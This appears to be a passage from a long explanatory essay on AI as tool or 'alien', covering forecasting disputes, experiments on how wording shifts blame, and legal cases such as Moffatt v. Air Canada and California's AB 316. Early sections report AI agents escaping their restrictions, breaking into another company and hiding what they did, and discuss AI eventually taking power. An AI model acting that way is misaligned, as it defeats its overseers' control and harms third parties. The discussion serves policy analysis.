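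Both sides want people to limit how much power AI has, but they disagree about whether people will keep doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations have strong reasons to hold back, while the AI Futures Project expects competition to weaken those reasons. In its view, a company that lets AI run its research will get ahead of one that checks every step, and each extra permission will look reasonable when the company grants it. If the group is right, companies will have granted many such permissions before AI is able to take power that nobody offered it.

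The early part of the dispute is therefore much more about companies and governments than about machine minds. Knowing how often companies give their systems access that they later regret would help more than evidence that a model is strange or a list of the people who built it, since neither of those settles the dispute.

The AI Futures Project calls AI a being, but it still pays attention to AI's makers. Alexander and his colleagues take a much darker view of the makers than Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025, and say they want to be ready for a world of AI companies under "semi-messianic Silicon Valley visionaries".

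In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to a writer who agreed with them about the economy but not about danger. He thought the new abilities that emerge in AI models made them fundamentally different from earlier technologies and justified restricting what companies may release. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they again argue for resilience, but they also discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for it. That reluctance is a serious difficulty for their view. Asking governments to prepare for harm is more moderate than asking them to stop a technology, but it does little good if governments don't prepare.

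### What the authors corrected in September 2026

On 14 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restrictions, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which lists what they had got wrong. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still building and testing a model, before release. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how unevenly AI improves, so the speed of its progress in hacking surprised them.

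The first of these corrections affects the structure of the original argument. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use across society, where habits and regulations slow adoption. They had added that the speed of research was "not directly relevant" to the question. But an agent can cause trouble during a test inside its own company, before any hospital or factory adopts it. Alexander and his colleagues had similarly argued a year earlier that slow adoption elsewhere would do little to hold back the AI companies.

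Critics say that calling AI alien draws attention away from what companies do. Avoiding that word evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about companies. Kapoor and Narayanan called AI a tool, kept companies in view throughout and still overestimated the precautions those companies would take.

They also became more concerned about cybersecurity. In 2025 they wrote that better tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders. By September 2026 they thought AI agents might soon make widespread attacks possible, and they called for urgent action to help defenders.

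Kapoor and Narayanan thought other parts of their view had held up. They had argued that AI's dangers would grow continuously, giving people time to respond. The agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. Kapoor and Narayanan credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies. These events are reasonable evidence for their position, although early warnings are only useful if somebody acts on them, and future agents may be better at hiding.

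They also kept their main recommendation. They still think extra money does more good spent on limiting what agents can do than on alignment, and they judged that known methods would have prevented the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. But they now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem and that companies will need new research as capabilities grow. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This would hold the companies responsible, as critics of alien descriptions want, without assuming that agents are easy to predict.

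### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project had also made forecasting errors. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, then brought forward his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, changed little.

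The forecasts jumped on 10 November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive version, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November.

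All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher would arrive. The simplest assumes no further acceleration in progress and still reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. Another extends the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues couldn't work out why their earlier model had been so wrong, and much of the change depends on METR's estimate for one company.

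The new forecasts are strong evidence against the "decades" in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, at least for research on AI itself. They don't settle whether progress will be continuous, which both sides expect. Alexander and his colleagues had already remarked that the slope of Mount Everest is continuous too, and that nobody would want to ski down it. The forecasts also don't show how quickly the rest of the economy will change, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main subject.

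The group's definition of the milestone also leaves room for human choice. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. This defines capability by what an employer would prefer. The company must still decide whether to hand over its research, and with what checks, which is a decision about power. Lifland and colleagues treat it as one, since their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and they ask companies to slow down.

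By November, both sides wanted AI companies to be more cautious. Kapoor and Narayanan would control the pace of development partly through standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Lifland and colleagues would prefer the whole industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement.

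## An auctioned AI portrait and experiments on wording and blame

On 25 October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. It is a blurred portrait of a man in a dark coat, with a line of algebra in place of a painter's signature. Christie's had advertised it as the first portrait by an algorithm to come up for auction, and told the public that it "is not the product of a human mind".

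*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists the people this description left out. Obvious, an art collective in Paris, selected, printed and sold the image, and kept all the money. Most of the code came from Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer who had published software online for making Renaissance-style pictures. Obvious seems to have changed it only slightly. The training images were works by Renaissance painters, taken from the website WikiArt. Ian Goodfellow had invented the underlying method, and three other researchers had developed the version Barrat used.

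Goodfellow's method, the generative adversarial network, trains two programs against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is a real painting rather than one of the generator's. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the generator's pictures look like paintings. The machine's supposed signature on the canvas was a formula for this contest that Goodfellow had published in 2014. The generator G is trained to minimise, and the discriminator D to maximise, the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), where D(x) is D's estimate of the probability that a real painting x is real, and G(z) is the picture G makes from random numbers z.

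Obvious and Christie's left people out without calling the program "alien". They described it as autonomous and presented it as the maker of the picture. A member of Obvious said that the software had "understood" the rules of portraiture and then produced new images by itself. This is a clear case of the practice that critics complain about, but it doesn't show whether such language changes anyone's mind about who deserves the credit.

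### Credit for a picture

Epstein and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, roughly 125 people read about an AI called ELIZA that made art with the help of four kinds of people. An artist trained the program, a curator chose a picture and took it to auction, a technologist wrote the learning algorithm, and a crowd supplied the training images. Some participants read that the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, while others read that it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Everyone then rated how responsible ELIZA and the people were, and answered four questions about how humanlike ELIZA seemed.

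Participants who found ELIZA more humanlike than the median rated its responsibility at 4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 among the rest. They also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, and rated the artist about the same as the others did. This counts against the idea that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so that giving more to the machine leaves less for people. But this is only a correlation, and participants who took ELIZA more seriously may also tend to assign more responsibility in general.

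In their second experiment, Epstein and colleagues varied how they described the AI. They recruited about 320 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose workers had labelled ImageNet. Half read about an AI tool that a human artist used, and half about an AI artist that acted independently and had humanlike traits. Those who read about the AI artist assigned more responsibility to ELIZA and less to the human artist, as critics would expect, but they also assigned more to the technologist. The responsibility assigned to the crowd and the curator did not clearly differ between the groups.

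These shifts were about 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about an AI artist would rate the technologist as more responsible about 60 per cent of the time. The effect was larger when participants divided an award or a fine of $400,000. Those who read the agent version assigned more of the money to the technologist and less to the artist, a shift of roughly half a standard deviation.

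In the case of the portrait, Obvious was the artist, and Barrat and Goodfellow were the technologists. If the public reacted as the participants did, Obvious's motto, "creativity isn't only for humans", made its own contribution seem smaller and made Barrat and Goodfellow, whom it hadn't paid, seem more important. Participants still ranked the artist first under both descriptions, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

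### Does the company lose any blame?

Critics usually worry more about blame than credit, and about companies rather than artists. In 2020, for example, Stanford Medical Center's plan for its first COVID-19 vaccines covered only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors, even though it included some administrators and people working remotely. The leadership apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. Some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

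Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, used this case and others like it to test whether people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and blame others less. In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories about AI systems that had done something wrong, and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI got about 8 per cent, the programmer 40 and the company 35. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

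In the second study, Joo varied the description of the AI. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Others read the same story about a program with no name or hobbies. This time they rated each party's blame separately from 1 to 7, so blaming one more didn't require blaming another less. Tay got a rating of 3.0 and the nameless program 2.4. Describing the AI as a person didn't lower the company's rating, which was 6.0 with Tay and 5.6 with the nameless program, though that difference could easily be chance.

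In Joo's third study, 101 people again divided 100 per cent of the blame, this time for an AI showing a violent cartoon clip to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions, its share was 10 per cent instead of 6, and the company's was 23 instead of 29. This is the most direct support in Joo for the idea that companies escape blame, but it is weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and got p-values of 0.04 and 0.045. Two-sided tests would have given about 0.09 for both, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Also, when shares must add up to 100, any increase in the AI's share has to reduce someone else's. The company's blame fell only in the two studies with that rule, so the rule may have produced much of the result.

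Tay and Tony are both odd characters, and few companies would describe their software that way. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, studied wording that companies do use. They quote a Google blog's claim that Gemini "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code", which makes the product the subject of active verbs. Their participants read about "Dr. AI", which had given patients dangerous health advice. One version presented Dr. AI as an agent, the other as an instrument. According to Freire and colleagues, the wording affected how participants divided responsibility between the AI and its creators. This experiment is closer to what critics worry about than one with a guitar-playing AI, because a press office could make the same change in wording without anyone noticing.

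In the portrait experiment, describing the AI as an agent made its maker seem more responsible, the opposite of what critics would expect. The effect may depend largely on who else is in the story. The technologist who made ELIZA shared the story with an artist who used the program, and if the program did most of the work, its maker seems more closely connected to the picture than its user does. Dr. AI's company had no such user to take responsibility from, only patients. If that difference matters, describing AI as an agent could make a company seem more or less responsible, depending on whether someone else was operating the product.

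### Changing the story instead of the words

How much people blame an AI depends on what it does as well as how it is described. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the AI's actions in stories where a user and an AI together cause a theft from bank accounts. Participants rated each one's blame from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, the user scored 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked the AI only to make money, and it chose hacking by itself, the AI scored 74 and the user 50.

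In the most extreme story, the AI also chose the goal. It decided to seek power, worked out that money would help and robbed the banks. Its blame score was 73, practically the same as before. People seem to care who chose the crime, but they didn't blame an AI with its own ambitions any more than one that picked a bad method. Writers who hope to direct blame at a machine by making it sound power-hungry may not succeed, and critics may be worrying about them unnecessarily.

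People also held humans to a higher standard. Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and the human decided to hack the banks. The human scored 94, about 20 points higher than the AI had scored for the same decision.

Participants were willing to blame the AI's developer when the story included one. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the problem, and participants judged the developer to be about as much a cause of the theft as the AI that carried it out. Ratings of the user fell when the developer was included, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. So people can still blame the company behind an AI that acts by itself, provided that somebody mentions the company.

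Another result counts against critics' advice to use more technical language. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into two parts, a language model that made the plan and a software tool that carried it out. This description is fuller and less mysterious than "the AI", but where the AI had chosen the crime, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants apparently spread responsibility across everything the story named. The compared groups were recruited for separate studies, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the more technical description didn't shift blame back to the user, the only human in the story.

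These experiments also raise a doubt about the portrait study. In the agent version, the AI artist both sounded more human and did more by itself, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered. Participants who give more responsibility to a machine that did more of the work are responding to the facts of the story and haven't been misled. Critics object to blame shifting when the facts stay the same.

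### Fault that a machine can't bear

A court can't find an AI system at fault, because the system isn't a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people redistribute blame when they learn this. They gave 199 Americans the role of jurors in cases about generative AI, such as one in which a system deletes a business's data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Then they had to divide it again with the AI excluded.

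Most jurors never blamed the AI. The 36 per cent who did so in at least one of their two cases evidently did not all mean the same thing by it. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the blame because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate reason to blame the company. Another gave it 35 per cent for the same deletion but added that it could do this only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

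In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was left out, the juror assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell even though it had deployed the system. Under the simplest American rule, a victim's compensation falls in proportion to the victim's own fault, so on a loss of $100,000 the victim would receive $15,000 less.

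Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage and measure it by two standards. Under the stricter one, the company should take over the AI's whole share, and it didn't in 73 per cent of the verdicts that blamed the AI. Under the other, the remaining parties should keep their shares in the same proportions. (If the AI's share was a and another party's was s, that party's new share should be 100s/(100 − a), so the company in the example should have gone from 40 to 47.) By this second standard, blame leaked to victims or users in 27 per cent of the verdicts. The lower figure seems the better guide to what jurors were doing, because the higher one counts every verdict that didn't hold the company responsible for everything its AI did.

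In these cases, some of the blame for what a machine did fell on its user or its victim. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a similar pattern the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a machine absorbs the anger about it. Epstein and colleagues give the example of an airport kiosk employee whom passengers shout at when a flight is cancelled. Blame falling on users and victims is a more specific danger than companies hiding behind machines, and more worrying, because users and victims usually have the least money.

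Still, Nguyen and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions, so their experiment can't show that wording causes leakage. They did check whether jurors who see AI as more humanlike blame it more, and found almost no relationship. The correlations with blame were 0.12 for seeing AI as having abilities such as planning and 0.11 for seeing it as having feelings such as pain, and either could be zero. This doesn't quite contradict Joo, who asked about the mind of the AI in the story, while Nguyen's team asked about everyday AI systems. Someone may think of ChatGPT as a tool like a calculator and still be angry at a program that deletes files.

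### Trust in products and in metaphors

Critics also expect humanlike language to make people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), including Emily Bender, tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They invented sixteen products, in pairs such as two tutoring apps or two kinds of drone, and wrote two advertisements for each product. The humanlike version might describe a product that "knows" or "chooses" something, has a "neural" part or "tells" the user things. The other version avoided such language. Each of 954 participants saw all the pairs, with one humanlike and one plain advertisement in each pair, and chose the product they would trust more.

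When asked which product they would trust for themselves, participants chose the humanlike version 2,544 times (51 per cent) and the plain version 2,441 times (49 per cent). A gap that small could be chance, and with nearly 5,000 choices, it suggests that any overall preference for humanlike wording is only a few percentage points. However, Inie and colleagues found that people preferred the humanlike wording for recommendation systems and personal assistants and, in one of the two rounds, the plain wording for drones. The type of product mattered more than the wording, and participants' comments support this. One participant was more willing to trust AI to transport goods than to transport people, however it was advertised.

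Bender deserves credit for publishing a result that doesn't help her case. But the test was narrow. Participants had to choose a product even if they distrusted both, and they read a short text without using either product. Other researchers have found effects with cues much stronger than a verb in an advertisement. Epstein and colleagues recount a driving-simulator study in which Adam Waytz and others found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a human name and a voice that talked to them throughout the journey.

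Believing that an AI is clever may affect trust more than believing that it is human. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to do so. The study didn't establish that these beliefs caused the behaviour, but it fits poorly with the idea that people trust a chatbot because they mistake it for a person.

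Ordinary people's own descriptions of AI differ from the ones researchers give them. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 usable answers. They grouped these into 20 common metaphors, and "alien" isn't among them. A tool and a brain each made up about 10 per cent of the answers, a search engine 9, an assistant and a robot 8 each, and a computer 7.

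The public has its own ways of making AI mysterious, though. In about 6 per cent of the answers, people compared AI to genies, gods or figures from folklore, and in another 2 per cent they compared it to an unexplored place such as the ocean or outer space. Most of these people weren't frightened and wrote about wonder and discovery, or about a fairy godmother who grants wishes, although one participant compared AI to the Antichrist.

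Cheng and colleagues also measured how humanlike each metaphor was. They used a language model to compare the probability of sentences such as "He is a teacher" and "It is a teacher", and counted a metaphor as humanlike if "he" or "she" was more likely than "it". The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. Teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and computers, search engines and mirrors less so. The warmth implied by the metaphors rose by 41 per cent on the researchers' scale, while the implied competence fell by 8 per cent. In the same years that company leaders were warning about superhuman minds, the public was apparently coming to see AI as a friendly helper that sometimes gets things wrong, which is almost the opposite of an alien.

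The metaphors people use for AI are related to how much they trust it. Age, sex, race and how often people used AI explained 12 per cent of the differences in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15 per cent, and adding how humanlike, warm and competent the metaphors were raised it to 21 per cent. People who called AI a god or a brain trusted it slightly more than others did. People who called it a thief trusted it about 0.6 points less on a five-point scale, the largest difference for any metaphor, but only 57 people did so. People who called AI a tool, the description many critics prefer, trusted it no more or less than others did.

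Some metaphors that went with lower trust point to the human material inside AI. Besides the thief, these include the mirror, which reflects what people have written, and the "synthesizer", which combines existing pieces into something new. This might encourage critics who want people to remember where the text came from, though people who called AI a library, which also holds human writing, didn't trust it any less. The survey also can't show whether the metaphor or the distrust came first. Someone whose drawings ended up in a training set probably distrusted AI before being asked for a metaphor.

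### The word nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have tested the word "alien" itself, by telling some readers that an AI is an alien mind and others that it is a tool or a person. Melanie Mitchell counts "alien intelligence" among the metaphors that mislead the public, according to Freire and colleagues, but this is an argument and not a measurement. (Researchers have also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which is a question about a subject and not about this word.)

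The word "alien" may not work like the descriptions researchers have tried, because ELIZA, Tay and Tony were all humanlike and an alien is by definition unlike us. In Joo's first study, each step up the scale for seeing feelings and personality in an AI predicted about 4 percentage points more blame, compared with about 1 point for seeing awareness and planning. An alien with plans but no human feelings might attract less blame than Tony. It might also seem like the kind of clever, unfeeling adviser whose advice people took in the study of ChatGPT. Both guesses could be wrong, but they suggest that the word's effect on trust deserves as much attention as its effect on blame.

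The existing experiments also have limits that would apply to a test of "alien". Participants read a few paragraphs about an invented case and answer at once, with nothing at stake. A real scandal goes on for months, with journalists, lawyers and the company's press office describing it differently. Reading an odd phrase once may affect people less than hearing it for years, or people may get used to the phrase and stop noticing it. Most of the participants came from online panels in Britain and the United States, and Joo collected all the answers in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

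The most serious problem with the experiments on blame is that they give participants a list of who might be responsible. Critics say that people who hear about an alien or an artificial artist never think of the programmers, painters and data workers behind it. But a questionnaire that asks how responsible the company is, or the crowd that supplied the training images, reminds participants that they exist. Epstein and colleagues found that people gave even the crowd a fair amount of credit when asked, though nobody at Christie's was asking that question. A better test would describe the AI in different ways, ask readers to write down who was responsible, and count how many mentioned a human being.

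## The Air Canada chatbot and the defence that the AI acted alone

The best-known attempt to blame a chatbot in a legal dispute was Air Canada's, in a case about two plane tickets. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family.

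The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, which stated the opposite. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, one back for C$845.38. An airline employee had said on the phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

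Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, whose decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the source of the facts above. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it gave untrue or misleading information, that it did so carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information, and that the reliance cost Moffatt money. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point.

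Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but Rivers complained that it never explained why. He wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the linked page was correct. Rivers answered that customers had no way of knowing which part of the website to believe and shouldn't have to check one part against another.

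He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but the decision gives the total as C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$10 to an arithmetic mistake.)

### What Air Canada argued

The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of Air Canada's argument, though it is often quoted as the airline's own words. The BBC quoted it that way, and a briefing for California's senators later copied the BBC. The argument Rivers reports is broader and stranger, because it groups the chatbot with the airline's human staff. If it had succeeded, Air Canada wouldn't have been liable for a clerk who quoted the wrong fare either. Nothing in the decision suggests that the airline called its chatbot intelligent or claimed that it had behaved unexpectedly.

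Air Canada's argument may not have been carefully thought out. An employee represented the airline, and Daly (2024) points out in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among legal academics, that the tribunal generally excludes lawyers. Another academic in the discussion, Barry Allan, wondered whether the airline had borrowed from cases in which courts held that Google wasn't responsible for search results produced without human involvement. Allan was only guessing, but that argument would be closer to a claim that the machine acted alone.

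Air Canada's chatbot wasn't a language model. An airline spokesperson said it was developed before generative AI became available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked, but a person probably wrote its sentence about 90 days.

The case supports the critics less than its reputation suggests. Air Canada did try to disclaim responsibility for its own chatbot, over a sum that was small for an airline. But that argument didn't depend on anyone calling the chatbot alien, and it failed.

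### A small claim with old reasoning

The ruling does not bind other courts. The Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up to $5,000* explains that the Civil Resolution Tribunal handles most claims below that limit, and that a judge can take a case away from it if the issue is important enough to need a precedent. In a later dispute about an apartment building, the tribunal described its past decisions as "not binding", though it found them persuasive. Brent Arnold, a lawyer quoted in CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*, had never seen anyone make Air Canada's argument. He wanted to know how a higher court would rule if much more money were at stake.

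A higher court would probably also start from the principle that companies are responsible for their computers, because judges have applied it for half a century. Sookman's article *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) cites a 1972 case in which an American appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a renewal its computer had issued. The court reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers direct, and added, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

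That reasoning suits a simple chatbot but not a language model, since nobody writes a language model's sentences in advance. It could also give companies a reason to describe their products as autonomous, since it bases their liability on the computer having no will of its own. Rivers avoided this problem by never asking how the chatbot worked. Kelvin Low, another academic in the email discussion, approved of this approach and wrote that a company should expect liability for misrepresentations whether its technology is "deterministic or stochastic".

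Sookman, who practises technology law in Canada, objects that Rivers hardly explained why the airline had been careless. Air Canada could have described how it built and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. He expects later cases to depend on this kind of argument. It is a more promising defence than blaming the chatbot, and a company can use it without making any claim about what kind of thing its AI is.

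Companies may also benefit from AI's reputation for being unreliable. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot. If everyone knows that language models invent things, a court might find that a customer should have checked. A prominent warning can make that finding more likely, though Arnold thinks a strong enough warning would make the chatbot useless. Telling users that its AI is strange and unpredictable might therefore give a company a little legal protection, but telling them that it "may make mistakes" would protect the company just as well.

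### Sentient chatbots and electronic persons

Critics had warned about this kind of defence before Moffatt's case. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was sentient, an article in The Nation responded that claims of sentience were becoming an "escape hatch from corporate responsibility". Much of the article argues that talk of thinking machines is meant to persuade workers such as radiologists that employers can replace them. It says the escape from responsibility might be the greater danger, but gives no example of a company that had tried it. Google suspended Lemoine, which suggests that it did not want to use his claim as an excuse.

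The warning had more force five years earlier, when a parliament was considering a change to the law. In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the harder it is to regard them as simple tools. The usual rules might then fail to identify anyone who had to pay for the damage. They asked the European Commission to study several solutions, including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund. The last on the list was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". (A chatbot wouldn't have qualified, because the Parliament's definition of a smart robot required some kind of body.)

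In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) quotes Nathalie Nevejans, the French law professor behind the letter, as saying that personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed it, called the idea "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". By June the letter had 257 signatories, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by one of them.

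An invented example shows what they feared. Suppose a delivery robot with €100,000 of insurance injures somebody, and the damages come to €1 million. If only the robot is legally responsible, the victim loses €900,000, however rich the manufacturer is. Company shareholders already have this sort of protection, and supporters of electronic persons liked the comparison. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have a legal personality "like companies have", because it was unclear who else should answer for a decision the robot had made by itself. The letter, quoted by Gizmodo, replied that a company, unlike a robot, has human beings to represent and direct it.

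The signatories also argued that science fiction had led the Parliament to overestimate robots. They had a point, since the resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster. But this part of the letter is less convincing now. In 2018 Delcker could write that a program that played Go could do essentially nothing else, while a single language model now does many things. The argument about manufacturers has held up better, because the victims of an underinsured robot would be just as badly off however capable it was.

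The Parliament's position was also less friendly to manufacturers than Sharkey made it sound. The same resolution stated that for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". It added that the more autonomous a robot was, the more responsible its trainer should be, the reverse of the shift critics fear. Another item on the list looks more generous to industry. Under it, manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund could have had their liability limited, without anyone having to treat a robot as a person.

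Mady Delvaux, the MEP who led the work, answered that the Parliament had only asked the Commission to examine the consequences (Agence Europe, *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*). She told Delcker they might well decide it was "not a good idea". The EU has not created electronic persons.

### California's AB 316

California has outlawed the defence. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, covers lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

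The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), the briefing that borrowed the BBC's quotation, acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with this defence. Moffatt's case is its only example of anyone trying. Baker Botts, a law firm, writes that "some AI developers" have attempted it, so there may be other cases. Still, California seems to have acted mainly as a precaution. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored the bill, didn't want to wait decades while social media companies tested new theories in court. The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1.

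The law leaves several defences open. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a user falls ill. The company can't defend itself by saying the chatbot acted on its own. But it can argue that the illness had another cause, that nobody could have foreseen such an answer, or that someone else was partly at fault, such as a user who ignored a warning or another firm that had altered the model. Technology companies and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood why legislators wanted to stop companies from blaming an AI, but feared they would lose these other defences because courts would exclude all evidence about how the AI had behaved. The final text protects evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

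Foreseeability is the most important of these for the dispute about alien descriptions. "The AI acted alone" and "nobody could have known it would do that" can describe the same event, but AB 316 forbids only the first. A company that thinks of its model as an alien mind might find the second natural to argue. The argument would be awkward if the company had spent years telling the public that the model is hard to predict, because the victim's lawyer could reply that the company knew it was selling something unpredictable. A court might still want to know whether the company could have foreseen this particular kind of harm.

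Another problem is that AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI but still lets it blame its customer. This puts real jurors in a similar position to those in the mock trials described earlier, where some jurors who could no longer blame the AI moved part of its share of the blame to the user or the victim.

No published ruling seems to have applied the law yet. It may still have had an effect, because a sensible lawyer won't make an argument that the law forbids.

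### A promise that bound nobody

A recent Chinese case complicates the critics' view, because the company benefited from its AI not being a separate person. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used an AI application to look up a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang showed it evidence of the error, the application replied that it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Gowling WLG, a law firm, puts the promised sum at 100,000 yuan. Liang did so, seeking 9,999 yuan from the developer.

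The developer argued that the application's statements didn't express the company's intentions and that the company had taken proper care, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. In January 2026 the court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Sixth Tone reports that the court held that the AI "does not possess civil subject status" and so could not make a binding promise by itself. The developer also hadn't authorised it to make one on the company's behalf.

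Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat an AI as a legal person, but Moffatt won his case and Liang lost. Rivers attributed the chatbot's words to the airline, while the Hangzhou court attributed the promise to nobody. The facts also differed considerably. Moffatt had asked an airline about its own fares and spent money relying on the answer, while Liang already knew about the mistake when the application made its offer. Even if AI is only a product, as some critics insist, a court needs a separate reason to hold the company answerable for what the product tells people.

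### Liability for what nobody chose

Researchers can believe that AI systems act in ways nobody chose and still hold companies liable for them. An airline clerk has a mind of their own, but if the clerk misreads a policy and tells a passenger something no manager approved, the airline is normally liable. Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics, made a similar point to Gizmodo about the fear of unpredictable robots. She said that a cat also makes its own decisions, but the law doesn't hold the cat responsible.

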